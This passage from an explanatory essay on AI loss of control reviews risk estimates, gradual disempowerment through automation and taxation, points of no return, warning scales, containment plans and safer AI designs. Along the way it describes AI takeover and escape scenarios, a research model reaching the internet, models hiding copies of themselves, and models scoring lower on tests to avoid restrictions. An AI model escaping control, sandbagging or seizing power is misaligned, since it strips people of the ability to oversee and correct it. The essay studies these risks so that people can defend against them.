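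The forecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for an overall probability. Critics of multiplication would predict this gap, although the product of a group's medians need not match its median overall estimate even if every member is consistent. Carlsmith did not change his estimate much, because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on questions about the distant future was less proven. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics.

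Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He objected, among other things, that survival also requires many things to go right, so an argument for safety should have to multiply its premises too. Among reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Soares put the overall risk above 77% and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. That gap is too large for multiplication alone to explain, and the two disagree about the premises themselves, above all about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures.

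### The 2022 assumptions in late 2026

Cotra's assumption about training has held up best. Developers still train leading models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks. No one has yet shown that these models can do all of a scientist's work unaided, so it is uncertain whether the method scales as far as Cotra assumed. The rewards have changed more, because many now come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model cannot earn reward from these checks through flattery, but it may be able to exploit a badly written test. Cotra noted that many researchers considered fully automatic rewards more dangerous than human feedback.

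The assumption of a naive safety effort is no longer literally true. OpenAI's measures after the September 2026 incident, for example, went well beyond teaching a model to be polite. But the incident happened at a company that was already trying to contain its models, so a greater effort may not be enough.

Whether companies will race forward is harder to judge, because it depends on what they do just before their models could defeat humanity. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a leading company will stop to address a specific problem, but not that it would stop for as long as a solution took. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which suggests that competition has not eased.

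Cotra also simplified her story by having Alex learn almost everything in a sealed laboratory before its release. She expected companies to release and retrain models continuously over many years, which is closer to what has happened. Repeated release gives people more chances to notice problems, but companies already use AI heavily to build its successors.

Progress since 2021 bears mainly on two premises of Carlsmith's argument, that agents that plan are feasible and that there are incentives to build them. Companies are clearly willing to build such agents. But even if both premises were certain, his original estimate would still be below 10%, so anyone defending a much higher estimate needs evidence about whether people would keep control.

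## Could people lose control without any AI trying to take it?

Cotra and Carlsmith both worry about AI that would take power from people because power would help it reach its goals. A passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions, would not require any AI to seek power. In the best-known version of this argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), AI weakens people's influence simply by replacing them at work, in government and in cultural life.

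### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things that people want. People cause some of this deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest happens because these systems have always needed people to run. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers must still pay them enough to come to work, and a king who despises his subjects still needs them to grow food, pay taxes and fight. People can easily underestimate how much they benefit from this dependence, because no society has ever been without it.

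Most people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If AI could do their jobs more cheaply, employers that kept their human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs. People would then have less to spend, and companies would sell more to one another and build data centres and power stations instead of homes.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. A government with automated armed forces would no longer face that risk, so it could ignore protests more safely.

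So far, people have created and passed on nearly all stories, beliefs and customs. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out with them or leave them too poor to compete with their neighbours. If AI did the work and spread the ideas, a society could grow richer while its members adopted beliefs that harmed them.

People could lose control without AI disobeying anyone, if employers, ministers and readers each choose AI whenever it is cheaper, quicker or more entertaining. AI could also make existing bad incentives more harmful. For example, a company that profits from keeping teenagers on their phones at night could use AI to get much better at it.

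Normally, people can use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can ban a harmful product, customers can boycott a company, and journalists can embarrass a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder if all three drift at once. Companies with most of the money can lobby for friendlier laws and pay for favourable coverage. Governments that depend on those companies' taxes have reason to leave them alone, and people who have grown up hearing that human judgement is slow and unsafe may not object. Eventually people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Their loss might be relative, if they lived comfortably but had less and less influence, or absolute, if they could no longer secure food and shelter.

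The same links could also protect people, since citizens who still had both money and votes could use each to defend the other. The argument better explains why a decline would be hard to stop than why one would begin.

### A state that no longer depends on wages

Kulveit and colleagues say that no single transformative advance is necessary, because many small improvements could add up. However, their combined effect must still be very large. If AI did a tenth of all paid work, employers and governments would still need people for the rest. People lose their bargaining power only when AI can do most paid work. That threshold is close to the definition of transformative AI that many economists use, including Korinek and Lockwood in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). The scale of AI's effect removes people's influence in this scenario, whereas in Cotra's story the speed of change gives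 a misaligned AI its opportunity.

Taxation shows one way this could happen. Payroll taxes provide about 36% of American federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment, so labour provides roughly three quarters of federal revenue. A government cannot collect more from wages than workers earn, so if capital's share of income approached 100%, revenue from taxing labour would approach zero as a share of output.

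A hypothetical country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 10%. Its economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $60 billion. Automation then doubles output but cuts total wages to $20 billion.

| | Before automation | After, with the same tax rates | After, with capital taxed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages (billions) | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Tax from capital (billions) | 4 | 18 | 36 |
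| Total revenue (billions) | 22 | 24 | 42 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 22% | 12% | 21% |
| Share of revenue from wages | 82% | 25% | 14% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of wages disappear | 8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of capital income moves abroad | 1.8% | 7.5% | 8.6% |

If tax rates stay the same, the government collects slightly more money but a much smaller share of the economy, just as more people need its help. Doubling the tax on capital almost restores that share, but it also makes the government even less dependent on workers. Workers could once have cost the government 8% of its revenue by leaving, and now they can cost it only 1.4%. Owners who threaten to leave have gained about as much influence as workers have lost.

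A healthy budget is therefore no protection against disempowerment, because the argument about disempowerment concerns whom governments collect tax from. Much of the debate is instead about how much they can collect. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level. The average fall over the past 73 years has been 0.1% a year. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) is more pessimistic about the European Union. In its main scenario, automation shifts income towards capital, which is taxed more lightly, and automating more public services worsens the finances of all but two member states.

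Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption as wages decline. That would give governments an interest in citizens' spending, but only a weak one if most of the money citizens spent came from the government. At a later stage, AI systems might absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that don't serve human consumption at all. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on the capital of such systems would be the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year. This assumes that people could still make the systems pay the tax.

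Some governments already live mainly on income that their citizens do not earn. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI output, compares a future AI economy to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their rulers have spent heavily on citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass tax laws before governments lose their reasons to do so. But even oil states need human soldiers, officials and doctors, so an automated state might depend on its people even less than they do.

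### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), but with a different cause. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep whichever works best. This method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would make society better, because nobody can quickly score the answer. Christiano expected machine learning to improve people's ability to achieve measurable goals far more than their ability to achieve goals that are hard to measure.

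Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As society became more complicated, they would need AI to find the problems and choose the measures, and would have to judge that AI by another measurable target. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction.

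Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described "going out with a bang", in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis allows many of them to fail together. That would be an active loss of control, and he expected the two problems to interact. One commenter worried that readers would picture both outcomes as bloodless, even though AI could turn that world's robotic armies against people. The warning also applies to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a slow loss of control might stay peaceful only until people tried to reverse it.

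Christiano assumed that developers would fail to make AI try to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if AI mostly followed instructions, because the people and organisations giving them would be competing with one another.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Disempowerment" can mean several different losses. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes three:

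- **Domination:** AI has illegitimate power over people, meaning that it can get them to do things they otherwise would not do. Power over others is not always domination. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things they find meaningful.
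- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world under one human dictator would not fully meet this definition, because a human would still be making those decisions.

Bales was writing about AI that actively seizes power and set the passive route aside, but his terms still help to describe that route. People who lived well on payments from a government they could not influence would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would involve incapacitation too. Domination is harder to judge. Some philosophers think the mere ability to control someone counts as domination, even if nobody uses it. On that view, an automated state that could starve its citizens at will would dominate them however generously it treated them.

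Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he thinks the case for expecting this is speculative. In a footnote, he allows that many AI systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he does not pursue the idea.

### Evidence of over-reliance and lost skills

Researchers have mostly studied how AI affects individuals, and Bengio and colleagues collect some of the results in the 2026 Safety Report. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much and discount contrary information.

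Another study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using it. A third found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. In a further study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking, though this may be because people who think less critically use AI more.

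These results are a long way from a civilisation losing control. The people labelling data could correct the mistakes but did not always bother. The clinicians lost a little of one skill, and a hospital could have them practise regularly without AI. A whole society would lose control in this way only if people in many essential professions lost their skills at about the same time and society could not cope while they relearned them. Bengio and colleagues report the suggestion that many individual losses of autonomy could add up to something larger, but they call this "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to measure it. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions will keep those decisions under human control.

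There is even less evidence that AI has removed the need for workers. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. So by early 2026, employers still depended on people almost as much as before.

### Owners, voters and officials

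Tom Davidson, who studied explosive growth at Open Philanthropy, doubts that everyone would lose power even if AI did all the work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition from newly made AI workers might push wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax whatever remained. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality, with a small number of people holding most of the power, which he considers a serious danger but not the disempowerment of all humanity.

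However, the value of property depends on courts and police enforcing the owner's rights. Owners who lost their property would have nothing to fall back on if nobody needed their labour. Christiano's essay describes investors who legally own increasingly profitable companies, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing that they are influencing the world.

Formal power can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he does not decide how to spend them. But the monarchy's history is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing, because English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

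Voters might be able to prevent gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical sectors, let AI-run companies grow only if they have proved trustworthy, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems do not all share the same goals.

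*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep these rights while AI came to make the real decisions. Each time an institution bypassed human judgement, its staff would become less able to exercise it, until they lacked the expertise and standing to challenge AI's decisions. This is a theory about a future around 2049, not a finding about any existing government. If it is right, voters should pass such laws early, while officials can still tell whether anyone is obeying them.

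### Warnings from aligned AI

Davidson's other main objection is that if developers had solved alignment, political and business leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent AI advisers where current policies were heading. Only a few countries and companies lead the development of AI, so relatively few people would have to agree to change course. Because the process would be gradual, they would also have time to learn from it. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

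He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long, because developers would have millions of AI systems working on alignment during the years a gradual decline would take. If those systems were honest enough to make progress, AI would become steadily better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would again be AI that seeks power.

This objection depends on people wanting the truth and acting on it. To make the best case he could for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagined about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers who preferred flattering AI to honest AI. In his scenario, people who profited from handing over control would adopt beliefs that justified it and dismiss warnings as attacks on their status. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

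It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry might advise against any reform that would weaken the ministry, even one that would benefit both citizens and the minister.

Relying on AI advice also carries a risk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer might test the system before release and correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but after a year of good advice, the user might follow an answer they would once have questioned. Truthful advisers would still be very valuable, but people would need a way to check that they were truthful.

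### Choosing to delegate

People might also hand over control because they want to. Davidson argues that this could be a very good outcome if AI were well aligned, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. In such a world, he says, leaving important decisions to people would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. Aligned AI might increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want.

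Delegation that people can take back is not disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it.

The choice to hand over control may also be less free than it looks. If all of a company's competitors have replaced their managers with AI, the company can keep its human managers only if it can afford to lose business. And when people willingly give up control permanently, they also make that choice for those who voted against it and those not yet born.

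## Is there a point after which control cannot be regained?

If people can lose control permanently, there must be some moment or period after which they can no longer regain it. Writers on AI risk have proposed several candidates, but most of these mark when losing control becomes possible. That may be long before people lose control, if they ever do.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The oldest candidate for such a point is the gaining of what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom mainly had in mind one superintelligent system far ahead of everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such a lead is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world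 may also be harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to survive other people's attacks.

The lead would have to be enormous. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano noted that the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest share of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought a small group could get so far ahead only through a rapid change that surprised most of the world. For example, if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. If the change were slow, competitors would have time to respond, and governments might seize the company's assets.

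Probably no one could recognise a decisive advantage at the time. One participant suggested that the United States may have had one in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. This exchange took place almost seventy years later, and the question was still disputed. If the United States did have such an advantage, other countries were exposed to domination only temporarily, because it did not use the advantage to take over the world and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949.

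### Two kinds of vulnerability

In 2025, Carlsmith described a "global vulnerability condition" in which humanity stays in power only because AI systems choose not to seek power, because people actively restrict what those systems can do, or because of some combination of the two. If both protections failed, one or more AI systems would have a real chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

Such a condition can take many forms. A company might believe that its security would stop an AI from escaping, or it might know that the AI could escape and rely on the AI's motives to keep it from trying. The danger might come from one system, from several that work together, or from several that independently stop taking orders. Carlsmith also distinguishes global from local vulnerability. An AI that could secretly interfere with its own training, but could not escape or take over, would create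 only a local vulnerability.

How easily an AI could take control affects whether it would try, since it could lose the benefits of cooperating if it failed. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that risk, while most global vulnerability conditions would leave some of it. Carlsmith adds that such an advantage would let the AI choose among many methods, including some that did not conflict with its other values.

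Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid a single all-powerful AI, because weaker systems could help to guard it. But people would then depend on those weaker systems, which might cooperate with the AI they guard or stop obeying for reasons of their own. He therefore expects global vulnerability of some kind if AI development continues on its present course. Tools that do not plan or pursue long-term goals, and security that humans can check for themselves, could make people less dependent on AI guards.

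Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has everything it needs to cause a loss of control, or could get it without further human help, and only a trigger is missing. This state can arise without any AI seeking power. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. As an example of a malfunction, they cite early language models that, when asked about one very rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute". The same kind of unexpected error could be disastrous in a system that ran a power grid.

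Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" when it is on its way but has not yet happened. They think most societies in this state would eventually lose control, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. People might create this state themselves by giving AI more access to keep up with competitors, or AI might gain that access by getting around its restrictions.

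However, "eventually" could mean almost any length of time. If the chance of a disastrous trigger is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A disaster becomes more likely than not within seven years if *p* is 10%, and within 693 years if *p* is 0.1%. If the yearly risk started at 1% and better safeguards halved it every year, the total risk would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues recommend keeping the loss suspended indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, which makes sense only if people can keep the yearly risk very low.

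### Russell's transition and the point of no return

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", in which AI becomes capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that Russell adds that such transitions are "not sharp" and that people would no longer have a say in what happens. This description combines AI's ability to override people with the outcome that they have no say. An AI might have that ability for years without using it, and people would still have a say during that time, though only because the AI allowed it.

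The headline claims that AI has entered this transition, and Gardels writes that Russell thinks AI has crossed the threshold. Russell is more cautious in the quotations. He speaks of what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", and says most people he talks to think the world has passed an earlier point, at which the time left before the transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control. If the transition is six years away and a solution would take ten, the world has already passed that point, even though no AI can yet escape human control.

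Nobody can observe this earlier point directly, because both lengths of time are guesses. The opinions of Russell's acquaintances are weak evidence about either. But if this point has passed, people could still reverse that by slowing AI development or speeding up research on control.

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* is about the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He calls this the point of no return and thinks it could come years before any AI rules the world. For example, a company might keep a superhuman AI safely confined while competitors prepare to release similar systems that nobody knows how to align. If there were no time to persuade the competitors to stop, the outcome would be settled before any AI had escaped. AI that is good only at persuasion could also make politics so partisan that governments no longer take warnings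 seriously.

Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years, and that it may have begun to fade years ago. In that case any single date would be an approximation. People would also disagree about the date, since a head of government may still have options long after a researcher has none.

| Threshold | What changes | Could people observe it at the time? | Could they reverse it? | Exposure or loss? |
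|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | An AI becomes able to dominate the world | Doubtful | Perhaps, until the AI uses it | Exposure |
| Global vulnerability | Human power comes to depend on AI's choices and on restraints | Partly, by testing the restraints | Yes, by withdrawing AI, at a cost | Exposure |
| State of vulnerability | AI has or can get everything but a trigger | Partly, since people can see what access they grant | Yes, while the loss is suspended | Exposure |
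| Russell's transition | AI can achieve its goals against people's wishes | Not precisely | Perhaps early on | Some of each |
| Russell's earlier point | Too little time remains to solve control | No, only estimate it | Yes, by gaining time | Exposure |
| Kokotajlo's point of no return | People can no longer do much to change the outcome | Probably only afterwards | No, by definition | Loss of influence |

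### A fast timeline and a slow one

A threshold may be a moment or a long stretch, depending on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people respond. If a warning comes when AI has half the ability it needs to escape, people have until that ability doubles to act.

Suppose that AI's ability to escape doubles every three months, the rate at which researchers have found AI improving at choosing experiments in AI research. In January, a company's tests show that its model has half the ability needed. By April the model can escape, but the company tests only every six months, so it doesn't find out until July, when the model has twice the ability needed. If a government responded to the January warning by passing a law a year later, it would face a model with eight times the ability needed. In this case the threshold is effectively a single moment, which falls between two tests. If AI's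 ability doubled every two years instead, the company would run three more tests before the model could escape.

Some people in the industry expect something closer to the fast case. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents might become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). This is a forecast of what AI could do, and taking over the internet would not by itself give the agents a decisive strategic advantage.

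A slow timeline might involve people forgetting how to manage without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1: *H*, human skill, and *D*, the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part represents learning, which happens only through the work people still do themselves. The second represents forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. The constants α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε = 0.01 lets people relearn a skill from nothing. Delegation grows when AI is better than people and when others are already delegating.

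In simulations by Park and colleagues, long-run human skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI's ability is below 0.80 of an expert's. It drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. This collapse, which they call abrupt, is abrupt only relative to AI's ability. If AI improved by 0.01 a year, the collapse would take at least ten years. Even after a sudden leap in AI, people would lose their skills gradually. At the rates the paper estimates, doctors who delegated everything would lose half their skill at finding growths in the bowel in about eight months, but pilots would take 29 years to lose half of theirs at keeping track of a flight.

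Suppose a country lets AI run its electricity grid from 2030, and its engineers lose their skill at the same rate as the pilots. They would still have 79% of it in 2040 and half in 2059. No year in this decline would stand out. The decisive event might be the retirement of the last engineer able to restart the grid by hand, and colleagues might not recognize it as a threshold.

Park and colleagues think such a loss would be nearly irreversible. They estimate that recovering from zero skill would take roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, far longer than institutions plan for. But their own equation implies a faster recovery, because learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped delegating altogether, they would regain half of full skill after about 4.6/α. With α at 0.2 a year, for instance, that would take 23 years rather than 500, which is still a very long time to be without a reliable grid.

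The threshold is also hard to apply to real AI. Park and colleagues used exam and coding scores to put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the critical level of about 0.85, but a system can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. Their practical suggestion, to do some tasks without AI, does not depend on the exact figure. In the model, people who do a fifth of their tasks this way keep most of their skill.

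Even if people could relearn their skills, institutions might not pay for the retraining. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would rationally keep using AI. The threshold would depend on how fast AI progresses and how deeply institutions delegate to it. A rich or determined government could still rebuild the expertise, so this is a weaker kind of irreversibility than Kokotajlo's.

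### Five warning levels

Since no single point is easy to see, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They watch for seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Above a baseline at which nobody has seen any of these, there are five levels:

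1. **Low:** the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. **Medium:** isolated incidents happen in real use, or several studies find the same sign.
3. **High:** incidents form a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more signs appear together.
4. **Severe:** incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and systems conceal what they are doing or work against safety measures.
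5. **Emergency:** controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is spreading on a large scale.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation, at least in theory. At level 4, their ability to change course "may start to break down". So even a scale with numbered levels doesn't mark exactly where control can no longer be regained.

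Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world is at now, but they report that all seven signs have appeared in real use as well as in experiments. By their own wording, then, the world had reached at least level 2 by February 2026. They also acknowledge that AI might cause a loss of control in ways nobody foresaw, that dangerous systems might already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI might act too fast for people to contain it.

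An AI that hid its behaviour well would also keep the reading low, because the scale rises only when people notice incidents. And an AI might get past its restrictions before any customer had used it, as an internal research model at OpenAI did in 2026. The scale therefore suits the slow timeline better than the fast one.

### Containment and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses what people should do once an AI is outside their control. It adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In the first case, people need a plan to contain the AI, remove the threat and recover. In the second, no response plan can help, so people have to act beforehand.

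Containment means cutting off what AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. A hostile AI would adapt, so he recommends deliberate, increasingly severe steps, which people would keep in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. Reconnecting too early could undo the containment, because the AI might have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and computers.

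The last step, shutting down power across whole regions, could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Leaders might hesitate to order it even if it would work. Gruetzemacher therefore counts food reserves and backup power as protection against AI, because they would help people survive a shutdown and make a threat to order one more believable.

Preparation could also make it possible to regain control in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible, though doing so would still be extremely damaging. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, and power stations could have physical switches that no software can override. Whether people have passed the point of no return would then depend partly on what they had built beforehand, as well as on how capable the AI was. But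 Gruetzemacher doesn't discuss how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, which they would have to do before anyone could justify cutting off a country's electricity.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can recover only if they have ways to absorb failures, reset and rebuild at every level that matters. After a shutdown, a hospital would need generators, staff who could work without software, and a government still able to deliver fuel.

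### Drawing a line without knowing where the danger begins

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could identify the point of no return in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts do not agree on which abilities AI would need to cause a loss of control, or at what level, and setting appropriate risk thresholds remains difficult. Tests may also fail to show that a model has already passed a threshold. Models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, and in some experiments they scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

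Abilities may also be more dangerous together than separately. An AI that can deceive people but cannot copy itself is easier to stop than one that can do both, yet developers usually set a separate threshold for each ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking early forms of abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Tracking them would show whether AI was getting closer to a threshold, but not how far away it was.

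The usual reply is that people can set limits short of that point without knowing exactly where it is. They can also choose limits that are easy to recognize because people would have to cross them themselves. Nobody can say exactly when an AI becomes able to bring down a power grid, but a company knows when it gives an AI control of one. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, critical resources and AI's ability to expand itself. Such limits would not stop an AI that could take those powers without permission, so people would have to set them before any AI could do that.

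Early lines also delay useful technology, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore real ones. Uuk and colleagues argue that clearer concepts and better measurement would reduce the risk of both overreaction and inaction. As a simple test, an early line is worth its cost *c* if *c* < *pL*, where *L* is the loss it might prevent and *p* is how much it lowers the chance of that loss. If a delay cost $50 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, its expected benefit would be $100 billion, twice its cost.

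Both *p* and *L* are too uncertain for this calculation to settle where the line should be. The better argument for drawing it early is that people can move it later if it proves too cautious, but cannot undo a permanent loss of control. This argument supports temporary limits more strongly than permanent bans, and it requires someone to keep checking whether the limits are still needed.

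## Can AI transform the world and stay under human control?

People can set limits on AI only if they can still choose what kind of AI to build and how to use it. Some researchers think that, with the right choices, AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did while people stay in charge throughout. The definitions allow this because AI could be either transformative or out of control without being both.

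| Transformative? | Under human control? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Thousands of separate AI systems do most of the world's office and factory work, and their operators can correct, replace or switch off any of them |
| Yes | No | Copies of Cotra's imaginary model, Alex, transform science and then seize power |
| No | Yes | A hospital uses AI to translate letters to patients and can change supplier whenever it likes |
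| No | No | An agent copies itself onto rented computers in many countries, pays the rent by writing advertisements, and nobody can find every copy |

The self-copying agent would barely affect the economy, and people can lose control to much weaker AI under Chin and colleagues' broad definition.

The table shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Transformation could make loss of control more likely even though the two are logically separate, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely. Anyone who expects transformation with control has to explain what would keep AI under control as it became more capable. Eric Drexler, Yoshua Bengio and Anthony Aguirre would build a different kind of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mostly on the way people adopt and supervise it.

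### Alternatives to general agents

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many limited AI systems divide the work and nobody needs a general agent. Each system provides a service, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of Drexler's examples is a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. It might contain more knowledge of physics, history and psychology than any person has, but Drexler expects that training it for quality and efficiency would make it use this knowledge only to translate.

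The services would become general by working together. Suppose a farmer wants to spot diseased vines in drone photographs. One service would work out what the farmer means, others would design, write and test a program, and another would monitor how well it worked in the vineyard. AI research could speed up in a similar way, as AI took over one research task after another without any single system rewriting itself. Agents would still exist, but Drexler said in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* that they "are not central, they are products".

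Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against Bostrom's fears. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, very high intelligence can go with a small, short-lived goal. A system that only has to translate a page has little use for money and no need to still be running tomorrow. Instrumental convergence mainly applies to agents with open-ended goals about the distant future.

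Drexler did not think such a world would be safe. Bad actors could use the services, companies could use them to make addictive products, and someone could still use them to build a dangerous general agent. He also wanted more research into whether groups of services might begin to behave like an agent. However, he was too relaxed about the research stage. He thought basic AI research could be fast and open-ended without causing problems, and that mainly systems in use needed careful management. But the model that reached the internet at OpenAI in September 2026 was an internal research model in training.

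Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, would separate understanding from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer was. The system could help scientists, and help developers study how to build smarter AI safely. It could also check other companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was above a set limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would block an action estimated at 1 in 500.

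Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. An AI that learned from such results might learn to improve its accuracy by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose keeping the training objective independent of the system's real-world interactions. They also suggest asking only counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the answer.

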